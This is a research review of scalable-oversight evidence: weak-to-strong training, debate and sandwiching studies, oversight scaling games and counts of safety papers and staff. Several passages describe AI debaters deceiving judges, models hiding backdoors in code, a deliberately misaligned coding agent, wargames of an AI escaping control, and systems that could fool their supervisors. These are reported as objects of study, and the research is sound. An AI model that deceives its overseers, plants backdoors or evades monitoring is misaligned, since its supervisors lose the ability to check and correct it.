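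The group had much less success improving PGR. They had the student correct its own training labels and then trained a fresh copy on the corrected ones. They also tried removing the 10% of labels that disagreed most with simple classifiers built on the student's internal activity, and replacing the teacher's labels with those classifiers' predictions. None of these helped consistently. The confidence method beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from it at these model sizes, so it may still work for larger models.

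The EleutherAI researchers suggested that ordinary training on weak labels might already bring out nearly everything the student knew. But some students still fell short of their ceilings, which is hard to explain unless the ceiling models learned something new from the correct labels. If they did, PGR measures more than how much existing knowledge a method brings out, and even a method that brought out all of it might never reach 1.

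*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a different explanation for the gain, based on complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75% if the two models know different things and the student combines them. Like the gain for the assisted people in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, this gain would shrink as the stronger model learned more.

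### What the proofs assume

Later theorists tried to explain when weak labels are enough. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a proof with an experiment in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained 154 snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another, saved at different stages of pretraining, on labels from a 1-billion-parameter teacher. The tasks were to predict which answers people would find more helpful or less harmful.

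Early snapshots failed to beat the teacher. For one of the models, this was true of about the first 15. Later snapshots improved and then levelled off. In the mathematical model that Yao and colleagues used to explain this pattern, the student's expected error after long training is at most about

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where δ is the size of the training steps, G measures random noise, μ is how strongly training pulls the student towards the right answer, and φ is the bias that the teacher's mistakes introduce. Smaller steps reduce the first term. The second remains however long training continues, and doubling the teacher's bias makes it four times as large.

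Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a simple two-layer network whose pretraining has narrowed down where a concept lies but has not located it. They proved that a weak teacher can efficiently guide the network to the concept without erasing its other skills. For example, if the network receives 10,000 numbers as input and pretraining has narrowed the search to 100 dimensions, it needs on the order of 100^(3/2), or 1,000, training examples, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Its accuracy still cannot exceed a limit that depends partly on the teacher's errors.

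In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion about existing methods. They assumed that a language model can answer in several ways, such as with different personas, and that alignment changes how often it uses each. Under these assumptions, they proved that a student trained on a weak teacher's labels keeps some error no matter how much data it gets, because it also learns the teacher's faults.

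They found a different error when the strong model rewrites the weak labels before training. Suppose the strong model uses the desired persona 20% of the time, and seeing a weak answer multiplies the odds of that persona over the undesired one by nine. The odds change from 0.2 : 0.8 to 1.8 : 0.8, so the strong model writes 69% of the new labels in the desired persona and 31% in the undesired one. Rewriting more labels this way does not change these proportions.

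Somerstep and colleagues also described an idealised procedure that avoids both errors. It uses the weak answers only to identify which persona people want, then trains the student on the strong model's own answers in that persona. They tried it on GPT-4o-mini with weak answers from four smaller models. Training directly on the weak answers made the student less accurate, and training on rewritten versions of them did not fully transfer the persona. The procedure avoided both problems, but they warned that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

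It also requires the different ways of answering to be different enough to distinguish. If they give identical answers on every training example, as the honest and dishonest warehouse systems could, the weak answers would not indicate which one the developers want.

All three proofs assume that pretraining has given the strong model something close to the right concept. That is plausible for helpfulness or a persona, which people have written about at length. When Burns and colleagues described pretraining leakage, they were unsure whether the assumption holds for knowledge that no human has. The snapshots show that the effect needs pretraining, but they cannot distinguish knowledge stated in the pretraining data from knowledge the models inferred.

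### Whether anyone repaired the stand-in

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to make experiments of this kind more like the hard case, though it tested related methods, which try to get true answers from a model with no labels or with labels only for much easier questions. Canavan and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had been too easy because truth was usually the most noticeable difference between the examples.

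The researchers took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, which they picked at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation or changing the tense usually made much less difference. In another test, the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, and almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

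They also trained methods to recognise malicious computer commands using examples that were 99% or 100% safe. Most did poorly. The best result came from a method trained on a separate set of easy questions, and only with a large model.

These results from Canavan and colleagues do not refute weak-to-strong training, which they did not test. But they noted that it relies on similar confidence methods, which reinforce whatever features are already most salient in the model. They warned that without ground truth, this failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. EleutherAI likewise concluded that developers would need a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision, even if a model happened to generalise well.

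Compared with what Burns and colleagues asked for, this later work leaves large gaps:

| Request in 2023 | Closest later work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Make copying as easy as it may be for superhuman models | Canavan and colleagues' tests with misleading but noticeable features | The same tests on students trained by weak teachers |
| Remove pretraining leakage | Yao and colleagues' snapshots | Language tasks whose answers people have not already demonstrated |
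| Try complicated written answers | Somerstep and colleagues' persona test | Long pieces of work that the teacher cannot judge |
| Use human teachers | None of these studies | A comparison of human and model errors |
| Train another model hard against the resulting reward model | None of these studies, though Yao and colleagues measured reward-model accuracy | Evidence that the reward model stays reliable |

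Researchers have confirmed the effect and explained it much better, but they have done little to repair the stand-in. They have not mainly raised the score (PGR) either. EleutherAI tried to and mostly failed, though the AI agents Anthropic assigned to the problem in 2026 also worked to increase it. The relevance claim has good support for this experiment, because the score collapses when the strong model can trivially copy its weak supervisor, and the available proofs assume knowledge that may not exist. A high PGR is therefore weak evidence that weak supervision will succeed in the hard case, though these findings do not show that it will fail.

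The history fits less well with the claim that measurability drives the choice of problem. Burns and colleagues listed as an advantage that their experiment "does not require working with humans, so feedback loops are fast", and later studies kept that advantage. But one of the original researchers told Demski that they had not been working on the method because it sometimes does not work. If measurability were the only reason people kept working on a problem, this researcher would have had good reason to continue, because the method had a clear score and a widely replicated effect.

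## Debate and sandwiching experiments: which questions they use and what they found

Debate has worked best on questions about a text that the judge is not allowed to read. It has helped little or not at all when the judge can see everything the debaters see. This supports the relevance claim, because supervisors in the hard case may be unable to follow a system's reasoning even when they have all the evidence.

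### People working with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from two existing sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions, many of them on specialist subjects. QuALITY contains questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15–30 minutes to read, but the researchers allowed only five minutes. Participants answered 100 questions with the help of a language model that often made mistakes, then a different 100 without it.

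| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimate for experts or unhurried readers | 90% | 94% |

The researchers simplified Cotra's design by using the published answers instead of recruiting experts, and by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which nobody could show them in the hard case. They seem to have learned little from this feedback, since their accuracy rose only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

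The human scores on MMLU and QuALITY each come from four people. A fifth person in each group scored far higher than the others when working without the model's help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). The researchers excluded both because sandwiching requires a model that can do something its supervisors cannot. They acknowledged that excluding them made it harder to notice cases where the model's help was useless.

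The model raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong 19% of the time on MMLU.

On QuALITY, one participant's most reliable tactic was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer and check the model's claim against it. On MMLU, where participants had no text to consult, they learned to trust the model's facts, distrust its long chains of reasoning, and ask about each possible answer separately to expose contradictions.

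### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people read a science-fiction story from QuALITY and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge could not read the story itself, only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The 19 people who took turns debating and judging included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

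Hiding the text from judges gives researchers both a weak supervisor and an answer key. Judges cannot look up the answer, and because the stories are fictional, they seldom know it already. In 91% of cases, the judge began by giving each answer a 45–55% chance. But a careful reader of the story can usually find the answer. The researchers used only questions that most hurried readers had got wrong and every unhurried reader had got right.

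They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with language models as debaters. For the main results, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model picked the most persuasive.

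| Who argued | Who judged | Judge without help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The judge model in the last row scored about 93% when given the story. On a larger set of questions, debate recovered about 60% of the performance gap between judging without the story and judging with it (PGR).

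The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is less certain than it looks (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues started collecting data in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, and the group of debaters changed in the meantime.

Judges did no better with the GPT-4 debaters than with a single adviser. The debaters offered little useful evidence and often repeated quotations. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

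Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. If this carries over, a company could get more truthful answers by training debaters simply to win. However, the researchers mostly selected or revised arguments instead of training the debaters, and the models had already had training that favoured honesty. The models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, so the researchers chose plausible wrong answers to make concessions less common. Some of the advantage of arguing for the truth may therefore come from that training, and a deceptive system would not help its judge in this way.

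### What a quotation can settle

Suppose two debaters disagree about why a captain left his ship. One says he was afraid, and the other quotes an order telling him to leave. A judge who hasn't read the story can decide from the quoted order, because the judge understands stories as well as the debaters do.

Now suppose the debaters disagree about a long mathematical proof. One says step 23 is wrong and the other says it is right. Quoting the step doesn't help the judge, who has already read it and doesn't know enough mathematics to tell who is right. Obfuscated arguments are harder still, because even the honest debater cannot find the faulty step.

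Khan and colleagues acknowledged that the strong and weak sides in their experiment differed only in access to information. They expected useful forms of debate to require evidence the judge can verify, because otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct. They added that a stronger model may know things from its training that it cannot easily cite.

In one of their tests, model judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when debaters could both quote and argue, and least accurate when debaters could only argue. The checked quotations seem to account for much of the judges' accuracy in this setting, and free argument gave the dishonest side more room to mislead.

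### Questions with nothing hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran debates on nine sets of questions, using 128 from each. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Those six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one included images. The debaters were instances of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were models of different abilities.

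When the judges could not see the article, three of the four did better after a debate than when they answered alone. All four did best when they read the article themselves.

On the text questions with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
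| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They concluded that debate helped either slightly or not at all. They also reported that debate did no better than ordinary question answering in a limited test Khan and colleagues ran without hidden text, though the judge in that test was the same model as the debaters.

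Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably an easy baseline because the adviser is wrong half the time. So they also tried a version in which the model argues for the answer it would choose itself. A judge who heard only from that model tended to agree with it whether or not it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

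Those two effects can easily cancel out. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time. If an opponent raised the judge's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 4 points when the model was right, overall accuracy would hardly change (0.16 × 20 − 0.84 × 4 = −0.2 points). A developer trying to catch rare but serious errors might still prefer debate.

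The weak results do not refute debate, because the theory describes debaters trained on the judge's verdicts, and the debaters in these experiments had no such training. The judges had also probably practiced answering questions much more than judging arguments. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic for these reasons and suggested training judges for the task.

The study is also some evidence against the choice claim. The researchers could have kept to reading comprehension, where debate was already producing good scores. They thought the hidden text made earlier experiments less informative, so they moved to questions on which debate might fail. However, they kept the multiple-choice format, which comes with an answer key.

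### How success changes as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They had many language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to prevent this. They then gave each model a rating in each role using Elo, the system that ranks chess players. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

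p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it 9%.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. They admitted that this measure was imperfect. In their account, a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises roughly in a straight line, and levels off when extra ability no longer helps.

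They used the fitted lines to estimate the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, as in the plan to have each generation of AI help align its successor. The last column below gives the estimated chance of success when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

| Game | Guard's task | What happens as models become more capable | Success |
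|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among six players | Both roles improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | The judge improves and the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault hidden in a program | The Houdini improves much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | The Guard improves and the Houdini hardly does | 9.4% |

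These rates fall further for stronger systems and depend on how much each game favours the Guard. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles, and the final system is 400 points above the first Guard. If the game gives the Guard no advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. If it gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%. In this example, intermediate models therefore help only when the task strongly favours the overseer, and adding too many steps lowers the success rate again.

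The figure for debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed at random would be right in half of all two-sided debates. In the backdoor game, more capable Houdinis wrote more backdoors that worked, but these were no harder to detect. The backdoors were also simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. In the wargame, models wrote plans for a story and another model narrated the outcome, which is very different from an actual escape.

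These percentages poorly predict how well any company could supervise its next model, but they show how far results can fall short of ordinary safety standards even in a favourable game. Engels and colleagues mention that the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour.

### Supervisors who expect the model to be right

In consultancy, the adviser is wrong half the time, so judges learn to be suspicious. People who supervise a capable AI system will usually expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues tested that situation by giving 192 people questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, so someone who always accepted its answer would score 75%. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

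Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely, and the rest only had the conversation. The arguments improved accuracy on questions that GPT-4 had got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

In a second study, participants read longer answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. One group also received GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in its answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. The participants could look up almost anything, so access to information does not guarantee that supervisors will find a model's errors.

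Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, suggests that this difficulty may grow as models improve. It found that teams of people and AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, which is the hard case for oversight. When the people were better, the teams did better than either alone.

### A user who knows what the model does not

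*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) extended sandwiching from multiple-choice questions to a longer task. The aim was for non-experts to get a model to produce a professional requirements document describing everything a new website should do. The system divides the task into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options. Users can also answer that they do not know or do not care.

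The researchers prepared 37 target documents based on real websites and treated each as what the user wanted. In the main test, a language model that had the target document played the user. The researchers had already checked this model's behaviour against real users. Another model scored each finished document by counting how many of the target's requirements appeared in it.

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Guided choices |
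|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise a 54% improvement for Gemini from guided choices over free conversation, but free conversation did worse than no conversation at all for that model. Compared with no conversation, guided choices improved the score by 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude.

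In this experiment, the user holds the hidden text and the model has to find out what it says. People often struggle to explain what they want, so the problem is real, but it differs from catching a model's errors. A user who can recognise a good option may still be unable to tell whether the finished website contains a back door. The model also had no reason to mislead anyone.

### Which combinations are missing

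A few experiments do test weaker overseers against a hostile system. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. The method becomes more cautious after each observed harmful outcome, so it relies on feedback that may not be available in the hard case.

| Study | Ground truth | Main gap | Supervisor | Does the supervised side try to mislead? |
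|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Published answers | Knowledge on MMLU, reading time on QuALITY | People | No, but it makes mistakes |
| Michael and colleagues | Published answers | Information | People | Yes, when assigned the wrong answer |
| Khan and colleagues | Published answers | Information | People and models | Yes, when assigned the wrong answer |
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden article | Published answers | Information, plus ability for weaker judges | Models | Yes, when assigned the wrong answer |
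| Kenton and colleagues, nothing hidden | Published answers | Ability | Models | Yes, when assigned the wrong answer |
| Engels and colleagues | Known answers, roles and program tests, or a narrator's verdict | Ability, plus secret roles or plans | Models | Yes, on instruction |
| Recchia and colleagues | Known answers | Specialist knowledge | People | No, though one group reads arguments for both answers |
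| Zhou and colleagues | Target documents | Information that the user has and the model lacks | Mostly simulated users | No |
| Overman and Bayati | Observed harmful outcomes | Ability | Models and other automatic checks | Yes, by design |

Every study in the table has some form of ground truth, but researchers can simulate not having it by withholding the answers until the supervisors have finished. Khan et al. gave their human judges no feedback after initial training, while Bowman et al. and Michael et al. revealed the correct answer after each question or debate.

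None of these studies has people supervising a more capable system that is trying to deceive them about a question they couldn't answer even with all the evidence. When people judged dishonest debaters, they lacked information that the debaters had. The studies that pitted a less capable judge against a system trying to mislead it used models as judges. Recchia and colleagues came closest. Half the participants in their first study read arguments for a wrong answer on a specialist subject, but GPT-4 wrote those arguments on request and also supplied arguments for the right answer.

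Kenton and colleagues said they used models instead of people as judges to save money and work faster. This is modest evidence that convenience influences which oversight problems researchers choose, since it helped decide which version of the problem they studied.

Systems that have learned to mislead are also rare in these experiments. Most of the dishonest debaters were honest models instructed to defend a wrong answer. Ansh Radhakrishnan trained debaters with reinforcement learning in 2023 and reported promising results, but he too used QuALITY.

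### Use outside experiments

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) stated in October that there was no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. Companies may use methods that they have not described publicly.

The claim's accuracy also depends on what counts as scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues themselves report two practices that could be counterexamples if the term covers any use of AI to check AI. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, includes automatic reviews among the safeguards for the stage of AI adoption that Anthropic has reached. An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon said that staff had little choice but to have one copy of the company's GPT-6 Astra model read another copy's work. But neither account mentions opposing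 debaters or a test of whether the reviewer catches errors that people would miss.

Bodkin and colleagues also expect the volume of AI-written work to overwhelm reviewers long before the work exceeds their understanding. If so, the most urgent gap is in time. Among the experiments in the table, only Bowman and colleagues' five-minute limit was designed to create this gap.

If companies used debate in their daily work, researchers could learn how much it costs, how well judges concentrate over months, and which approved answers later turned out to be wrong. The lack of documented use does not show that debate would fail, since companies may see little reason to pay for two debaters when a judge alone often does about as well, as Kenton and colleagues found on questions where no information was hidden from the judge.

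## What counts of papers, people and money show about where effort goes

Oversight makes up as much as 39% of AI safety papers in one count and about 3% in another. The counts cover different organisations and years, but much of the gap arises because different work is classified as oversight in each. Either count gives limited support to the choice claim. Debate and weak-to-strong supervision are small areas, and researchers have crowded into other work that is easy to measure.

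### What three companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

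| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Models with deliberately planted faults | 1 | 1% |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
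| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The largest category includes debate and weak-to-strong supervision, but also ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. The last two already make chatbots less likely to offend users, whereas Delaney and colleagues considered debate too undeveloped to help with deployed systems. The 39% therefore doesn't show how many papers were about supervising work that people cannot check.

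Other researchers categorize this work differently. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts human feedback and constitutional AI under "value learning" and scalable oversight in a separate category. This taxonomy would split the 31 papers between the two categories.

The bottom of the table is better evidence for the critics. Only one paper was about planting faults in a model to test safety techniques, and none were about getting safe work out of a model that might be hostile. Both kinds of research deal with systems that could deceive their supervisors. But the second kind, known as control, was new at the time, and a later count of the whole field lists 22 papers and posts on it from a single year.

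Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post that shared the study, that he had looked through the data for the area he knew and assumed that all of it was fairly noisy. Delaney and colleagues had already corrected one version that left out relevant papers because of a fault in their code. They also warned that companies publish some kinds of research more freely than others. For example, interpretability results are fairly harmless to publish, while some robustness research would help attackers.

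### A year of work across the field

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the third yearly survey of the field by Arb Research. It covers December 2024 to November 2025 and lists about 800 papers, posts and other links under about 70 research agendas. The team collected more than 3,000 candidate links, filtered them with a language model and then sorted them by hand. They spent only about two hours on each agenda.

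Adding up the entries under each main heading gives 772 outputs, some of which appear more than once:

| Area | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models' behaviour from outside | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including deliberate attacks on models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Groups of AI systems, institutions and competing human values | 62 | 8% |
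| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

The 25 outputs on using AI to supervise or explain AI include 6 on debate, 4 on weak-to-strong supervision and 8 on supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents and goals are, has 10 outputs, as many as debate and weak-to-strong supervision combined. Extracting latent knowledge, which is close to the problem Wentworth's Alice gave up on, has 9 outputs.

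The agendas with the most outputs are attacks on current models, with 57, and sparse coding, with 44. Sparse coding splits a network's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. If a clear score were enough to attract researchers, weak-to-strong supervision should have attracted more of them, because its score, PGR, is among the clearest in alignment.

These comparisons depend heavily on what counts as oversight. If it also includes control (22 outputs), monitoring a model's written reasoning (17), and using existing models to align later ones (12), the total rises from 25 to 76, which is more than the total for theory. Small categories are also sensitive to decisions about single papers. For example, the four outputs under weak-to-strong supervision include Engels and colleagues' study of oversight games but not Somerstep and colleagues' 2025 paper on rewriting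 weak labels.

The reviewers also guessed which well-known hard problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), which collects these guesses, lists 26 agendas under the danger that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors and none under the problem that plans for averting an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to verify.

The labels are loose, so the zero may be less damning than it looks, even though scalable oversight targets this very problem. The 26 agendas include sparse coding and better data from human raters, but not weak-to-strong supervision, which has a different label, about software supervisors. The reviewers also judged that weak-to-strong research aims at cases of average difficulty. In their worst case, power-seeking is common and models can deceive their developers without having practised.

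Arb Research admit a bias that matters more than any of these labels. They tried to include early work that is hard to explain, but say they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. Because they searched for papers and posts, they would probably miss a researcher who spent the year thinking about the hard case and published nothing. The counts would therefore make streetlighting look common even if many people were working on the hard case.

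### Papers, staff and money

The review also estimates how many people work full-time on each agenda. These estimates are rough, but they give a different picture from the papers:

| Agenda | Outputs | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models by correcting their outputs | 18 | More than 500 |
| Safeguards against misuse of deployed models | 6 | 100 or more |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 17 | 10–100 |
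| Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training | 17 | 10–50 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | 4 | 2–20 |

Safeguards produced at most 0.06 outputs per person, while research on harmful behaviour spreading from narrow training produced at least 0.34, more than five times as many. The second area therefore looks nearly three times as large in a count of papers, although more people probably work on safeguards. The second area also grew rapidly after a striking first result that other teams could build on, and areas like that will always look large in a count of papers.

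Most of the staff in the table work on adjusting current models, mainly in companies' post-training teams. The review lists this approach's assumptions, including that models will not easily learn to deceive without practice. Given those assumptions, the staff numbers are strong evidence that most effort goes to cases easier than the hard one. They are weaker evidence of streetlighting, because companies need this work to sell their products and would pay for it even if nobody could measure its contribution to safety.

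Counts of people or papers also don't measure influence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any major American university it tracked. A few papers from one of these companies may influence the field more than dozens from elsewhere.

Money is even harder to trace. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* aimed to show funders what others had funded and how much they had spent, but said this "proves to be hard". The 2025 edition does not compile funding figures, though it mentions scattered amounts, such as more than $1 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving for research on harmful behaviour spreading from narrow training. Without comparable figures for debate or theory, nobody can use such amounts to work out each area's share of funding.

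The yearly reviews cannot show a trend either. The number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, but the reviewers think the field grows by only around 20% a year. At that rate, growth would explain about 60 of the 500 extra links. Most of the rest presumably appeared because the reviewers searched more thoroughly and changed the categories.

### What researchers call important

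A good way to test the choice claim would be to ask the same researchers which problems matter most and how they spend their time. Interviews and surveys that cover only risks and plans give part of the answer.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with experts about how AI might cause disaster and what could prevent it. Many expected the first human-level AI to be a larger version of current language models with some additions, while a smaller group thought it would take bigger breakthroughs. As with Soares's sharp left turn, the view a researcher holds largely determines whether they see studying today's models as sensible or as streetlighting.

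In a 2026 survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. The closest agenda in Arb Research's list, supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems, accounts for 1% of the outputs. This looks like a mismatch between concern and effort, but the conclusion is tentative because the survey was small, the two sources cover different people, and work on control and monitoring is also relevant to automated research.

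One respondent, a researcher, said such a risk might attract little measurable work because proposed red lines had less to do with the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion as they became more concrete.

### How one promising lead can narrow a search

In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, the economists Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied the effect using a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and data on genetic research. They argue that accurate information about one fairly good option can be enough to stop people looking for a better one, even when researchers are sensible and funders are patient.

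In one of their examples, five people choose among five projects in two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everyone who picks a project receives its full value, and after the first round everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth.

If nobody knows anything at the start, the five people try different projects and earn 3.6 each on average. There is a 67% chance that one of these projects is worth 15, in which case they all choose it in the second round. Over both rounds, each person earns about 14.6 on average.

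Now suppose they learn at the start that one project is worth 6. Anyone who explores instead gives up 2.4 on average in the first round, in return for a 20% chance of finding a project worth 9 more in the second. That chance is worth only 1.8 to them, so all five take the 6 twice and earn 12 each. Yet one person's exploration would have been worth 1.8 to each of the five, or 9 in total. They end up worse off because nobody is rewarded for what the others learn from them.

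Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with 180 participants in an online game. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems over two rounds. Each mountain hid one gem, with a 60% chance of a topaz (the least valuable), a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. In some games, the researchers revealed one gem before the search began.

| Gem revealed at the start | Effect compared with revealing nothing |
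|---|---|
| Topaz | No significant change in earnings or exploration |
| Ruby | Earnings 5% lower; share of hidden mountains explored 39 percentage points lower; chance of finding a diamond 56% lower |
| Diamond | Earnings 44.5 percentage points higher, as a share of the maximum possible |

Extra data therefore did harm only when it pointed to a middling option, in which case it reduced earnings slightly and discoveries greatly. The harm also depended on players being able to share a gem without losing anything. When a gem became worthless if more than three people chose it, data pointing to a ruby no longer lowered earnings, though it still reduced exploration. When only one person could profit from each gem, the effect disappeared.

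### The same pattern in genetics

The researchers then looked for the effect in four decades of studies linking genes to diseases. They scored each link by how strong the evidence for it was at the end of the period, and compared diseases by the best link scientists had found by 2000.

One of their examples is Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to one gene, and scientists concentrated on it. They identified the true cause, a different gene, only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited colon disease, found only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and had found the cause by 1991, with a similar number of publications.

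Across all diseases, those with a middling early lead were less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads. The paper's summary and introduction give a difference of 16 percentage points and an average delay of 2.8 years, but its results section gives smaller figures of 11 points and 1.7 years. The two parts also report different numbers of diseases (3,864 and 5,519), which may explain the discrepancy.

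Diseases with middling leads might simply have been harder to solve. To check this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study when mice have a matching one. Genes with a mouse match appeared in the literature 2.6 years earlier and were about 27% more likely to have been studied before 2000. Whether a disease's mouse-matched genes turned out to be middling leads was largely luck. When they did, breakthroughs were again less likely and came later.

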